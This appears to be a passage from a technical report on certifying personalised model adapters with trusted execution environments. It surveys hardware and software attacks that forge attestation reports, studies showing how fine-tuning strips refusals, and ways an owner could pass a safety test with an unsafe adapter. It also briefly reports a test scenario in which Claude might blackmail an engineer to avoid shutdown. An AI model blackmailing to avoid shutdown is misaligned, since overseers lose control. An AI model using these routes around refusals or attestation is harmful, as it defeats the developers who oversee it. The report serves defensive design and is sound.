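Intel's SGX for consumer PCs mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so the same data looked different each time. That version supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, Intel gave up this protection to support 1 TB on servers. Server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the encrypted value $C$ depends only on the key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $P$:

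$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, someone watching the memory traffic sees the same $C$ twice. They can't decrypt it, but they know the value has repeated. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", anyone who works out what one of the two encrypted values means can read that address from then on. A signing program can leak its one-time number $k$ this way because it handles $k$ in small pieces that take only a few possible values.

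WireTap used this weakness to extract an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the interposer's cost at less than $1,000, using second-hand electronics. The group behind WireTap then extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated laboratory instruments.

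TEE.fail worked on an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. The team stole the key that certifies the machine's other attestation keys, which let them certify keys of their own and sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a serious leak, but they did not steal AMD's own attestation key.

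Battering RAM is a cheaper and more active attack. The Hacker News (2025) describes a $50 interposer that behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses so that the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents on Intel and AMD servers. It works only with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the attack bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued for the team's previous attack.

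#### Nvidia's GPUs and shared keys

A stolen Intel key also undermines attested GPUs. An Nvidia GPU can sign a report about itself, but the processor's report has to establish that the GPU is attached to the machine doing the work. With a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model service that passed Nvidia's check with no TEE protection. Chantasantitam and colleagues' attested adapter training also combines Intel TDX with an Nvidia GPU, so its reports can be trusted only if the Intel key is secure.

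The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network worth about $57 million, where every participating machine holds the same master key inside SGX. They recovered the master key from a single machine without attacking the attestation key, and this exposed the private data of the whole network. Google's key service also shares its keys between copies, though its machines are in Google's buildings and Secret's could be anywhere.

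Networks like Secret let anyone who can produce a valid report join. WireTap advises against admitting arbitrary machine owners. Chuang and colleagues report that, after TEE.fail, several such networks began checking that machines were in a secure cloud. A stricter option is to list the processors known to be in safe places and refuse secrets to all others. Both checks serve the same purpose as a custody endorsement.

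Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for their TEEs, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix in new processors is also unrealistic. It notes that Intel discontinued the consumer version of SGX, which resisted these attacks, partly because its encryption was slow.

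### Old data in place of new

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that a processor reads back the latest value it wrote. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this gap to forge attestation reports. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line remains and still makes sense.

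Their interposer discards chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using outdated contents that still decrypt correctly. The attack doesn't require a leaked key or a bug in the victim's software. Parts cost $159 per device in batches of ten, excluding labour and research. The team published the designs, so later attackers can skip most of the research.

DDRop is the first active attack of this kind on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker makes old data persist in the tables that control access to memory, which gives the attacker's own virtual machine access to memory that TDX should protect.

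The team demonstrated two attacks on TDX that matter for personal training. In the first, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original settings without the victim noticing. On a training server, this would expose the user's messages. In the second, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. TDX then signed a genuine report containing the false measurement.

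That second result would let an attacker train an adapter without the data filter or safety constraint and obtain a report naming the approved program. TDX's stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stops one virtual machine from tampering with another. It would protect the user's messages from the debug-mode attack, but it doesn't prevent the forgery, because the attacker is changing the record of their own machine.

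DDRop also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, although the team demonstrated forged measurements only on TDX. Unlike forgeries made with a stolen key, DDRop forgeries have to come from the modified server, so a developer who discovers them can stop them by rejecting that server's processor.

### Attacks from the host's own software

An attacker needs physical access to the inside of a server to install an interposer. AMD's processors have also failed against attackers who control only the host's software, including the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and the BIOS, which starts the computer. SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from these attackers.

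#### The root secret in AMD's first SEV-SNP chips

AMD designed its attestation keys to survive flaws in old firmware. Each chip has a root secret, $s_{255}$, and derives a chain of others by repeated hashing:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives only secrets derived from $s_v$ and from values further down the chain. An attacker who breaks version 20 can hash forward to get the secrets of version 19, but would have to reverse the hash to get those of version 21. A developer who accepts only version 21 or later should therefore be safe.

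The design depends on nobody learning $s_{255}$. In May 2026, Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) extracted it from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 let them run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's stored secrets against reading but had not properly protected that storage against writing, which exposed the root secret.

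An attacker with the root secret can sign as any firmware version, so requiring the latest update doesn't help. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can put older firmware back on the server, which anyone who runs the server can do. A cautious developer would reject Milan processors altogether or accept only particular ones run by a trusted operator.

#### Mior and Skyfall

Two more attacks on SEV-SNP became public in November 2026. One of them, Mior, by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with the server during startup, when the security processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. *Mior* (2026) explains that an attacker can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so the processor's checks pass but important protections in the real table are never set up.

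The researchers could then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless one. An attacker can therefore use Mior to defeat proof of procedure, either by altering an approved training run or by forging a report for an unapproved one.

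Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. The team ran it on one model of AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think the two previous generations may be affected but had no machine to test this on.

Skyfall, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, needs only control of the hypervisor to read data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. In tests, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, though they had modified the virtual machine to pause at a convenient moment. *SKYFALL* lists the exposed data as the state of confidential virtual machines, decrypted processor updates, and a protected area used by system firmware. The list does not include AMD's attestation key, so Skyfall threatens users' messages more than the developer's proof.

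AMD treats Mior and Skyfall as flaws to fix. It lists new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers have to get the resulting BIOS update from their server's maker. A patch helps a developer only if the verifier rejects reports from unpatched machines.

Repeated attacks of this kind are a reason for caution. In 2025, *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same ownership table by overwriting eight bytes during start-up, which was enough to forge attestation values. In April 2026, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirected the security processor's traffic and also produced forged reports. AMD patched that flaw, but Mior is a separate one. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AMD's and Intel's November advisories covered more than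 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, with some fixes still pending.

Google's Recorder analysis runs on an AMD processor, so these flaws are relevant to services people already use. The attacker would have to be Google or someone who had taken over the firmware on its servers.

### A valid report from the wrong server

A genuine attestation report can still come from a machine the user never meant to contact. Phones normally connect to servers through TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The server sends a certificate that proves its name, and the two sides agree on encryption keys in an opening exchange called the handshake. Attested TLS adds an attestation report that identifies the software running on the server.

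*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's version of attested TLS and a draft internet standard. In both, an attestation report replaces the server's certificate, so nothing proves whose server it is. An attacker who controls part of the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If the attacker has broken that machine's TEE, they can read everything the phone sends. One compromised TEE therefore endangers every connection of this kind. Sardar had warned the IETF in February 2025 that the draft failed to authenticate the server even if attestation worked perfectly.

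Checking the server's ordinary certificate as well would address diversion but not relay attacks, in which the phone verifies a report from a genuine server while encrypting its data to a malicious one. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to test seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake, and found that all seven failed.

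The analysis assumes that the attacker has obtained a temporary private key from the genuine server. That is a substantial assumption, since the TEE is supposed to protect the key, but attacks like Skyfall show how such a key might leak. A simplified example explains the failure. Suppose the report contains

$$h(n \,\|\, pk)$$

where $n$ is the phone's nonce and $pk$ is the server's temporary public key. An attacker with the matching private key can forward $n$ to the genuine server, get back a valid report, and present it from their own machine. If the report instead contained a hash of $n$ and a secret shared by the two ends of this particular connection, a report from a different connection wouldn't match. But the keys that protect a user's data are ready only near the end of the handshake, which is why Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after it.

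The flaw affected Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the flaw.

The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable implementation on 22 July 2026, and the draft standard's authors withdrew it the next day. In September, the company Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month, and their own replacement protocol was still undergoing formal analysis.

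*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another option, TLSLatch. It attests the origin of the key material that the server contributes to the current connection, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Existing programs don't need to change, which would make it easier to adopt.

In personal training, diversion and relay attacks mainly threaten the user, whose messages might go to the wrong server. They threaten the developer's proof less because the report contains the adapter's hash. If an attacker diverts the job to another uncompromised server, the approved program still trains the adapter. The proof fails only if the other server can forge reports or alter the run.

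Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while Fabricked scored 5.9. The comparison is a little unfair because WireTap and TEE.fail have no score. Both would probably rank high where an attacker has physical access to the server, but the chip makers do not count them as vulnerabilities.

### What the chip makers promise

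Intel and AMD both treat attacks that tap or interfere with the memory connection as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change Intel's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD therefore plans no mitigations, and refers readers to the limits stated in its technical paper on SEV-SNP.

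This position is consistent for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers or other tenants. Guards and locks can then deal with physical attacks. Encryption that also guarantees freshness would be slow for a terabyte of memory.

The researchers reply that many customers buy the technology because they do not want to trust the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that their attack needs only one short visit. An employee or contractor could make that visit, someone could tamper with the server before delivery, or the authorities could compel access. Chuang and colleagues add that blockchain networks use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs each machine, the situation the chip makers exclude.

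According to Wombatech (2025), none of the three chip makers states the exclusions prominently. All three, including Nvidia, promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. Wombatech quotes HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero: "These features keep getting broken, but that doesn’t stop vendors from selling them".

The exclusions also conflict with the Confidential Computing Consortium's expectation that a TEE should resist basic tapping of the connections between components. WireTap and TEE.fail are attacks of this type using hobbyist equipment, and current server TEEs do not resist them. The researchers have the stronger argument whenever the machine's holder is the adversary, such as someone who wants to remove a model's refusals and has an attested server at home.

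### In a guarded data centre and at home

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software on the machine | Theft of SGX attestation keys, forged reports | Updates and new keys |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Theft of an SGX attestation key, forged reports | Guarded machines, no arbitrary owners |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, altered contents | Guarded machines |
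| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5 memory, control of the host's software | Forged Intel reports, leaked keys from programs on AMD | Guarded machines, a list of accepted processors |
| Milan root secret (May 2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version | Reject Milan, or accept only trusted operators |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One short visit, control of the host's software | Leaked data and forged measurements on TDX | Guarded machines; TDX's stronger mode prevents only some of it |
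| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, an attached device | Altered memory, forged reports | AMD firmware, with a BIOS update planned for December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Leaked data | AMD microcode and a BIOS update |
| Diversion in attested TLS (2026) | Control of part of the network | Connection to a different server | Check the server's identity too |
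| Relay in attested TLS (2026) | Control of part of the network, a leaked temporary key | Data sent to the attacker | Attest after the handshake |

An owner with a suitable Xeon or EPYC machine at home has every kind of access in the table. They control the BIOS and the hypervisor, and can fit an interposer in minutes with no guards to stop them. A report from that machine gives the developer almost no assurance if the owner is unwilling to follow the approved procedure. It may give even less than a report from a phone, because a specialist team took three months to break the Dimensity 7300, whereas the DDRop team has already published its designs.

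A phone owner doesn't have this access to a server in a guarded data centre. The operator does, but has little reason to help a stranger remove a model's refusals. Attested servers are therefore a much better choice than attested phones for a developer worried about phone owners, even though researchers have broken both kinds of hardware.

This advantage lasts only if the developer checks which processor signed the report, using a custody endorsement or its own list of machines. Otherwise, a phone owner could forge the report on a used server at home.

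A key stolen from a listed server would be harder to notice than one stolen from a phone. The training run in the earlier example takes $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which a data-centre GPU sustaining $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in 54 seconds. One server could therefore legitimately train 1,600 adapters a day. The limit of one report per day that works for phones would not work for servers, and 500 forged reports might look like normal use. The developer could instead compare the reports with a separate record of the jobs each server received.

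For a user who distrusts the operator, quick patches against attacks like Mior and Skyfall matter more than the building's physical security, but the user must rely on the operator to install them.

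## Whether an approved procedure produces a safe adapter

If an attestation report is true, the approved procedure ran on the owner's messages without interference and produced the adapter whose hash is in the report. The developer can still be wrong about how the adapted model will behave, because the procedure itself may weaken refusals. The evidence on this comes from experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

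### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that training on harmless data can make a model less safe. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Then they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers given the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second harmless dataset had a similar effect.

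Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. An approved procedure fixes both settings, so attestation can at least rule out reckless choices.

Those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters for four models of one to eight billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two over the data and less common after that. A Qwen model with four billion parameters gave harmful answers to 27% of the questions before training on school mathematics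 and 8.5% after. The smallest Llama model's rate rose from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on yes-or-no reading questions.

Some of the apparent changes in safety came from the way it was measured. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen model tended to answer safety questions with a single letter too, and the automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a comparison of adapter types, reports that the choice of base model and the kind of adapter also affect the result. A developer therefore has to test its own model with its own procedure rather than rely on someone else's figures.

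### One adapter per character

Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for adapters trained on real people's messages. The closest substitute is a role-play study, *Beware of Your Po!*, in which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on 95 characters, mostly well-known figures. On average, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

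Refusal rates varied widely by character. The model trained as Queen Catherine still refused 94% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The rate was 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 23.5% for Freddy Krueger, a murderer from a series of horror films. The training method was the same each time, so a developer who tests a procedure on a hundred volunteers could still be wrong about whether it will produce a safe adapter for the next owner.

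The characters Zhao and colleagues used include Freddy Krueger, and few people write like him. For ten of the characters, they compared training all the weights with training only an adapter, using three sets of harmful requests. The original model refused 95.1% of the requests on average, compared with 73.0% after training all the weights and 83.3% after training only an adapter. Even the smaller drop is large for a developer who has promised that the adapted model will behave like the original.

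### How much a data filter can catch

A data filter can remove openly harmful examples, but it would have to be very accurate. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary adapter training on ten harmful examples lowered one model's refusal rate to below 30%.

A personal history would mix such examples with thousands of harmless ones, which might dilute their effect. Dilution helped little in the experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), where the refusal rate fell to between 4% and 6% when 5% of the training data was harmful. In the earlier example, 5% of the 4,000 remaining messages would be 200, but if the 300 messages removed were 97% of the harmful ones, only about nine would remain. It is unclear how much damage nine among 4,000 would do.

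Small filters may also be much less accurate than this. Qi and colleagues checked 100 openly harmful requests and answers with 2023 moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, whereas GPT-4 recognised all 100 examples as harmful. Small classifiers have presumably improved since then, but a phone still can't run as large a filter as a data centre can.

*FedDetox* (2026) warns that everyday emails containing strong emotions can weaken the safeguards of a model that many devices train together, which it calls "unintended data poisoning". It proposes cleaning the data on each device, but a filter strict enough to remove angry or despairing messages would also remove much of what makes an adapter personal.

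A filter for harmful content also cannot prevent the losses that Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca, because those examples were already harmless. An alternative is to filter by similarity to the developer's original safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the durability of refusals depends partly on how similar those data are to the new training data, and suggests that companies measure this before fine-tuning. On a phone, the filter would need some summary of the safety data to make the comparison.

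### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, between models that shared the same base. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
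2. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on what remains, without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

The filter blocks every mention of cats, but a filter that checks content cannot remove the trait, because the trait depends on statistical patterns in the numbers.

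Nief and colleagues found that, in the open models they tested, the effect depended on using an adapter. It was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also usually required the same system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, in training and in use. For example, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 16, as in the earlier example, it mentioned them in 22.0% of answers with the matching prompt but only 13.1% with no prompt. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1.

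A personal adapter meets some of these conditions. It has an intermediate rank, and the phone's assistant probably uses one system prompt throughout. But people write most of their own messages, and nobody has shown that a person's writing can pass on traits this way. The risk is greater for text the assistant drafted, such as suggested replies the owner accepted. If an earlier adapter acquired a bad trait, its drafts might pass it to the next adapter. The developer could set the filter to exclude drafted text if the phone reliably records which text the assistant drafted.

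### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which narrow training has broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers, and this might help a developer choose what to test.

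Most message histories are much more varied than a dataset of insecure code, and they do not consistently show an assistant harming the person it is talking to. An owner's data resemble such a dataset more closely when they have one dominant bad pattern, such as a scammer's scripts. The results for villainous characters in Zhao and colleagues' study also suggest that a style of speech can affect refusals on unrelated subjects.

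The choice of layers to train also affects safety. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to adopt a persona in one domain and measured how far it spread to others. Unsafe personas spread more when training changed only the earlier layers than when it changed only the deeper ones, so an approved procedure could restrict adapters to deeper layers. This would not help with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, which spread almost fully to other domains whichever layers were trained. An owner who rewards agreeable answers could easily produce a sycophantic adapter that still refuses every dangerous request.

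### Safety constraints

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety constraint. One adds safety examples to the training loss, and the other keeps the weights close to the original model's. The penalty in the earlier protocol is the first kind.

The simplest safeguard is to mix refusals into the training data, but this helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, the share of its answers given the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the dataset lowered that share to around 20%.

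SafeLoRA instead corrects the adapter after training. Like *CSULoRA*, it uses the directions in which alignment moved the model's weights, and it projects the adapter's changes back onto those directions where they depart too far. It needs no safety examples or further training, so it would add little to a phone's workload. But the directions both methods rely on may also reflect other things the model has learned.

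SaRFT, Zhao and colleagues' own method, adapts the constraint to each character. For every training example, the program asks whether the answer is more probable from the original model with a description of the character, or from the same model with additional instructions to be harmful. If

$$\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x) > \pi_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the example goes into a risky subset. Training then penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on that subset. A personal version could replace the character with a short description of the owner. It would need only the base model and the owner's data, both of which are already in the TEE.

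Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on adapters for ten characters. They also tested SEAL, which trains a separate ranking system to favour safe examples. The role-play score measures how closely the answers match reference answers, so it roughly shows how much each method reduces personalization.

| Training method | Harmful requests refused | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.1% | 21.5 |
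| Ordinary adapter | 83.3% | 27.6 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 86.6% | 27.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 84.9% | 26.7 |
| SEAL | 93.8% | 24.2 |
| SaRFT | 93.6% | 26.4 |

SaRFT recovered most of the lost refusals and kept about 80% of the improvement in role-play. SEAL was just as safe but kept less than half of that improvement.

The SaRFT result would be hard to reproduce under a fixed approved procedure, because Zhao and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ separately for each character. For these adapters, $\lambda$ was 1 for Freddy Krueger and Gaston and zero for five of the other eight. A developer who never sees the data can't tune $\lambda$ for each owner. The approved program could try several values and choose by a fixed rule, but each trial would require another training run.

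SafeLoRA's results vary with the model and the task. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, it cut harmful answers from the larger Llama model trained on mathematics from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The safest version reached 2.5%, but accuracy dropped from 68.5% to 49.7%, close to the untrained model's 45.9%. For a Qwen model trained on science questions, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and made harmful answers more common.

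A third method, SaLoRA, restricts the adapter so that the model's internal activity on safety prompts changes as little as possible. According to *SaLoRA* (2025), ordinary adapters weakened safety even with clean data, while SaLoRA kept the rate of harmful answers near its original level. Later tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* gave partly different results. On harmless data, ordinary training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%, and SaLoRA raised it to 99%. When 5% of the data was harmful, the refusal rate with SaLoRA was only 12% to 16%. SaLoRA therefore suits a well-meaning owner much better than one who is trying to remove refusals.

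*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) proposes training user-specific adapters with a temporary "buffer" adapter attached. The developer trains the buffer beforehand to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the training program removes it once the user's adapter is trained. Since the model already complies while the buffer is attached, harmful examples should teach the user's adapter little. But every phone would have to store the buffer, and an owner who extracted it could use it to remove the model's refusals without training an adapter.

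### Testing the adapter inside the TEE

Filters and constraints reduce the risk but don't show whether a particular adapter is safe. The strongest remedy is to test the finished adapter. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) acknowledges that a server cannot inspect private adapters and calls for regular safety evaluations. The TEE could run such a test and sign the score.

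Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system like this for language models whose owners and auditors do not trust each other:

1. The model's owner can first prepare the model in a TEE, for example by compressing it. The TEE signs hashes of the versions before and after. Schnabl and colleagues say that this step could also include fine-tuning.
2. The owner and the auditor send the encrypted model, test code and test questions to a TEE. It runs the test in a sandbox and signs the overall result together with hashes of all three. The signed result goes into a public log.
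3. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited one. Each answer can carry a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

For a personal adapter, the training program could run the test as soon as training ended. Writing $Q$ for the test questions and grading code and $R$ for the score, the earlier manifest would become

$$M' = n \,\|\, h(W_0) \,\|\, h(F) \,\|\, h(T) \,\|\, h(\theta) \,\|\, h(Q) \,\|\, R$$

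The developer would certify the adapter only if $R$ was good enough.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed Llama model with eight billion parameters in a TEE on Amazon's servers, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. They reported that this cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The second figure appears to leave out the TEE, because their own prices were $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from not using a GPU, and they expect a version with an attested GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use. The TEE slowed the processor by about 10%.

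On a phone, the test would take about 23 minutes, compared with 15 hours for training. This assumes 300 prompts of 25 tokens each, answers limited to 50 tokens, and the speed assumed earlier of 100 billion operations per second. The test would process 22,500 tokens, and a three-billion-parameter model needs about six billion operations for each.

Grading the answers is harder. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' main judge has eight billion parameters and would need 4 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, about twice the memory the training requires. Searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that" takes little compute but doesn't show whether an answer is harmful. The program could switch off the adapter and have the base model grade the answers, though a small model may be a poor judge. A server could run a better judge, but the answers sent to it might contain details from the owner's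 messages.

### How much a perfect score proves

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If an adapted model fails each prompt with probability $p$, and the developer draws $n$ prompts independently from the requests it cares about, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

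With no failures in 300 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 500 prompts in each of Schnabl and colleagues' benchmarks would lower this bound to 0.6%. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 prompts with no failures, which would take almost four hours on the same phone.

The prompts have to be independent. If the 300 prompts were 30 requests worded ten ways each, and the model responded the same way to all ten wordings of a request, the test would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent prompts, and the bound would be 10%.

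Retries also weaken the result. An adapter with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 300-prompt test about 5% of the time, so an owner who could keep retraining would need about 20 attempts on average to get a pass. Limiting the number of nonces per phone would help here too.

The base model will probably fail some prompts, and the developer will want to know whether the model fails more often with the adapter. At the average rates in Zhao and colleagues' study, 300 prompts would produce about 15 failures from the base model and 50 with an ordinary adapter, a difference that is easy to notice. An adapter trained with SaRFT would produce about 19, and chance alone could easily account for the extra four. A short test can therefore detect a large loss of refusals but not a small one.

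### Passing the test without the wider property

The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, shows that a narrow test can mislead. Its test places Claude in fictional dilemmas where it might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the failure rate from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

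However, training on cases similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score just as much and led to better audit results.

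The same thing could happen to a personal adapter. The safety constraint holds the model's behaviour steady on a fixed list of prompts. If the test uses similar prompts, the adapter will tend to pass even if it has stopped refusing other kinds of harmful requests. The developer should test with kinds of requests that aren't on the list, and could send a fresh selection with each nonce.

An owner who knew the test questions could get an unsafe adapter to pass by adding refusals to those questions to the training data. Schnabl and colleagues encrypt their test data to prevent this. On a phone, the TEE would have to hide the test data from the phone's owner, which makes side-channel attacks relevant again.

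Different tests can also give opposite results for the same adapters. In Zhao and colleagues' study, ordinary adapter training reduced a Qwen model's refusals of plain harmful requests from 94.3% to 83.0%. Refusals of requests disguised to get around its safeguards rose from 45.6% to 52.3%, perhaps because the model had become worse at understanding the disguises. A developer who signed only the second score would have concluded that training made the model safer.

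The result of a safety test also depends on the test conditions. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when three particular words followed the request. An ordinary owner is unlikely to create such a trigger by accident. Still, Nief and colleagues show that an adapter's behaviour can depend on the system prompt, so the test should at least use the finished product's system prompt.

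A personal assistant may also remember facts about its owner and insert them into each conversation. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants with harmful requests worded as a particular user might word them, which can make the requests seem more legitimate and may make the assistant less likely to refuse. Knowing about the user can also make an assistant more cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), agents given a description of the user completed modestly fewer harmful tasks, and often fewer harmless ones. The training program could test the adapter together with the owner's memories, since both can stay inside the TEE, but the memories change every day and the certificate covers only the adapter.
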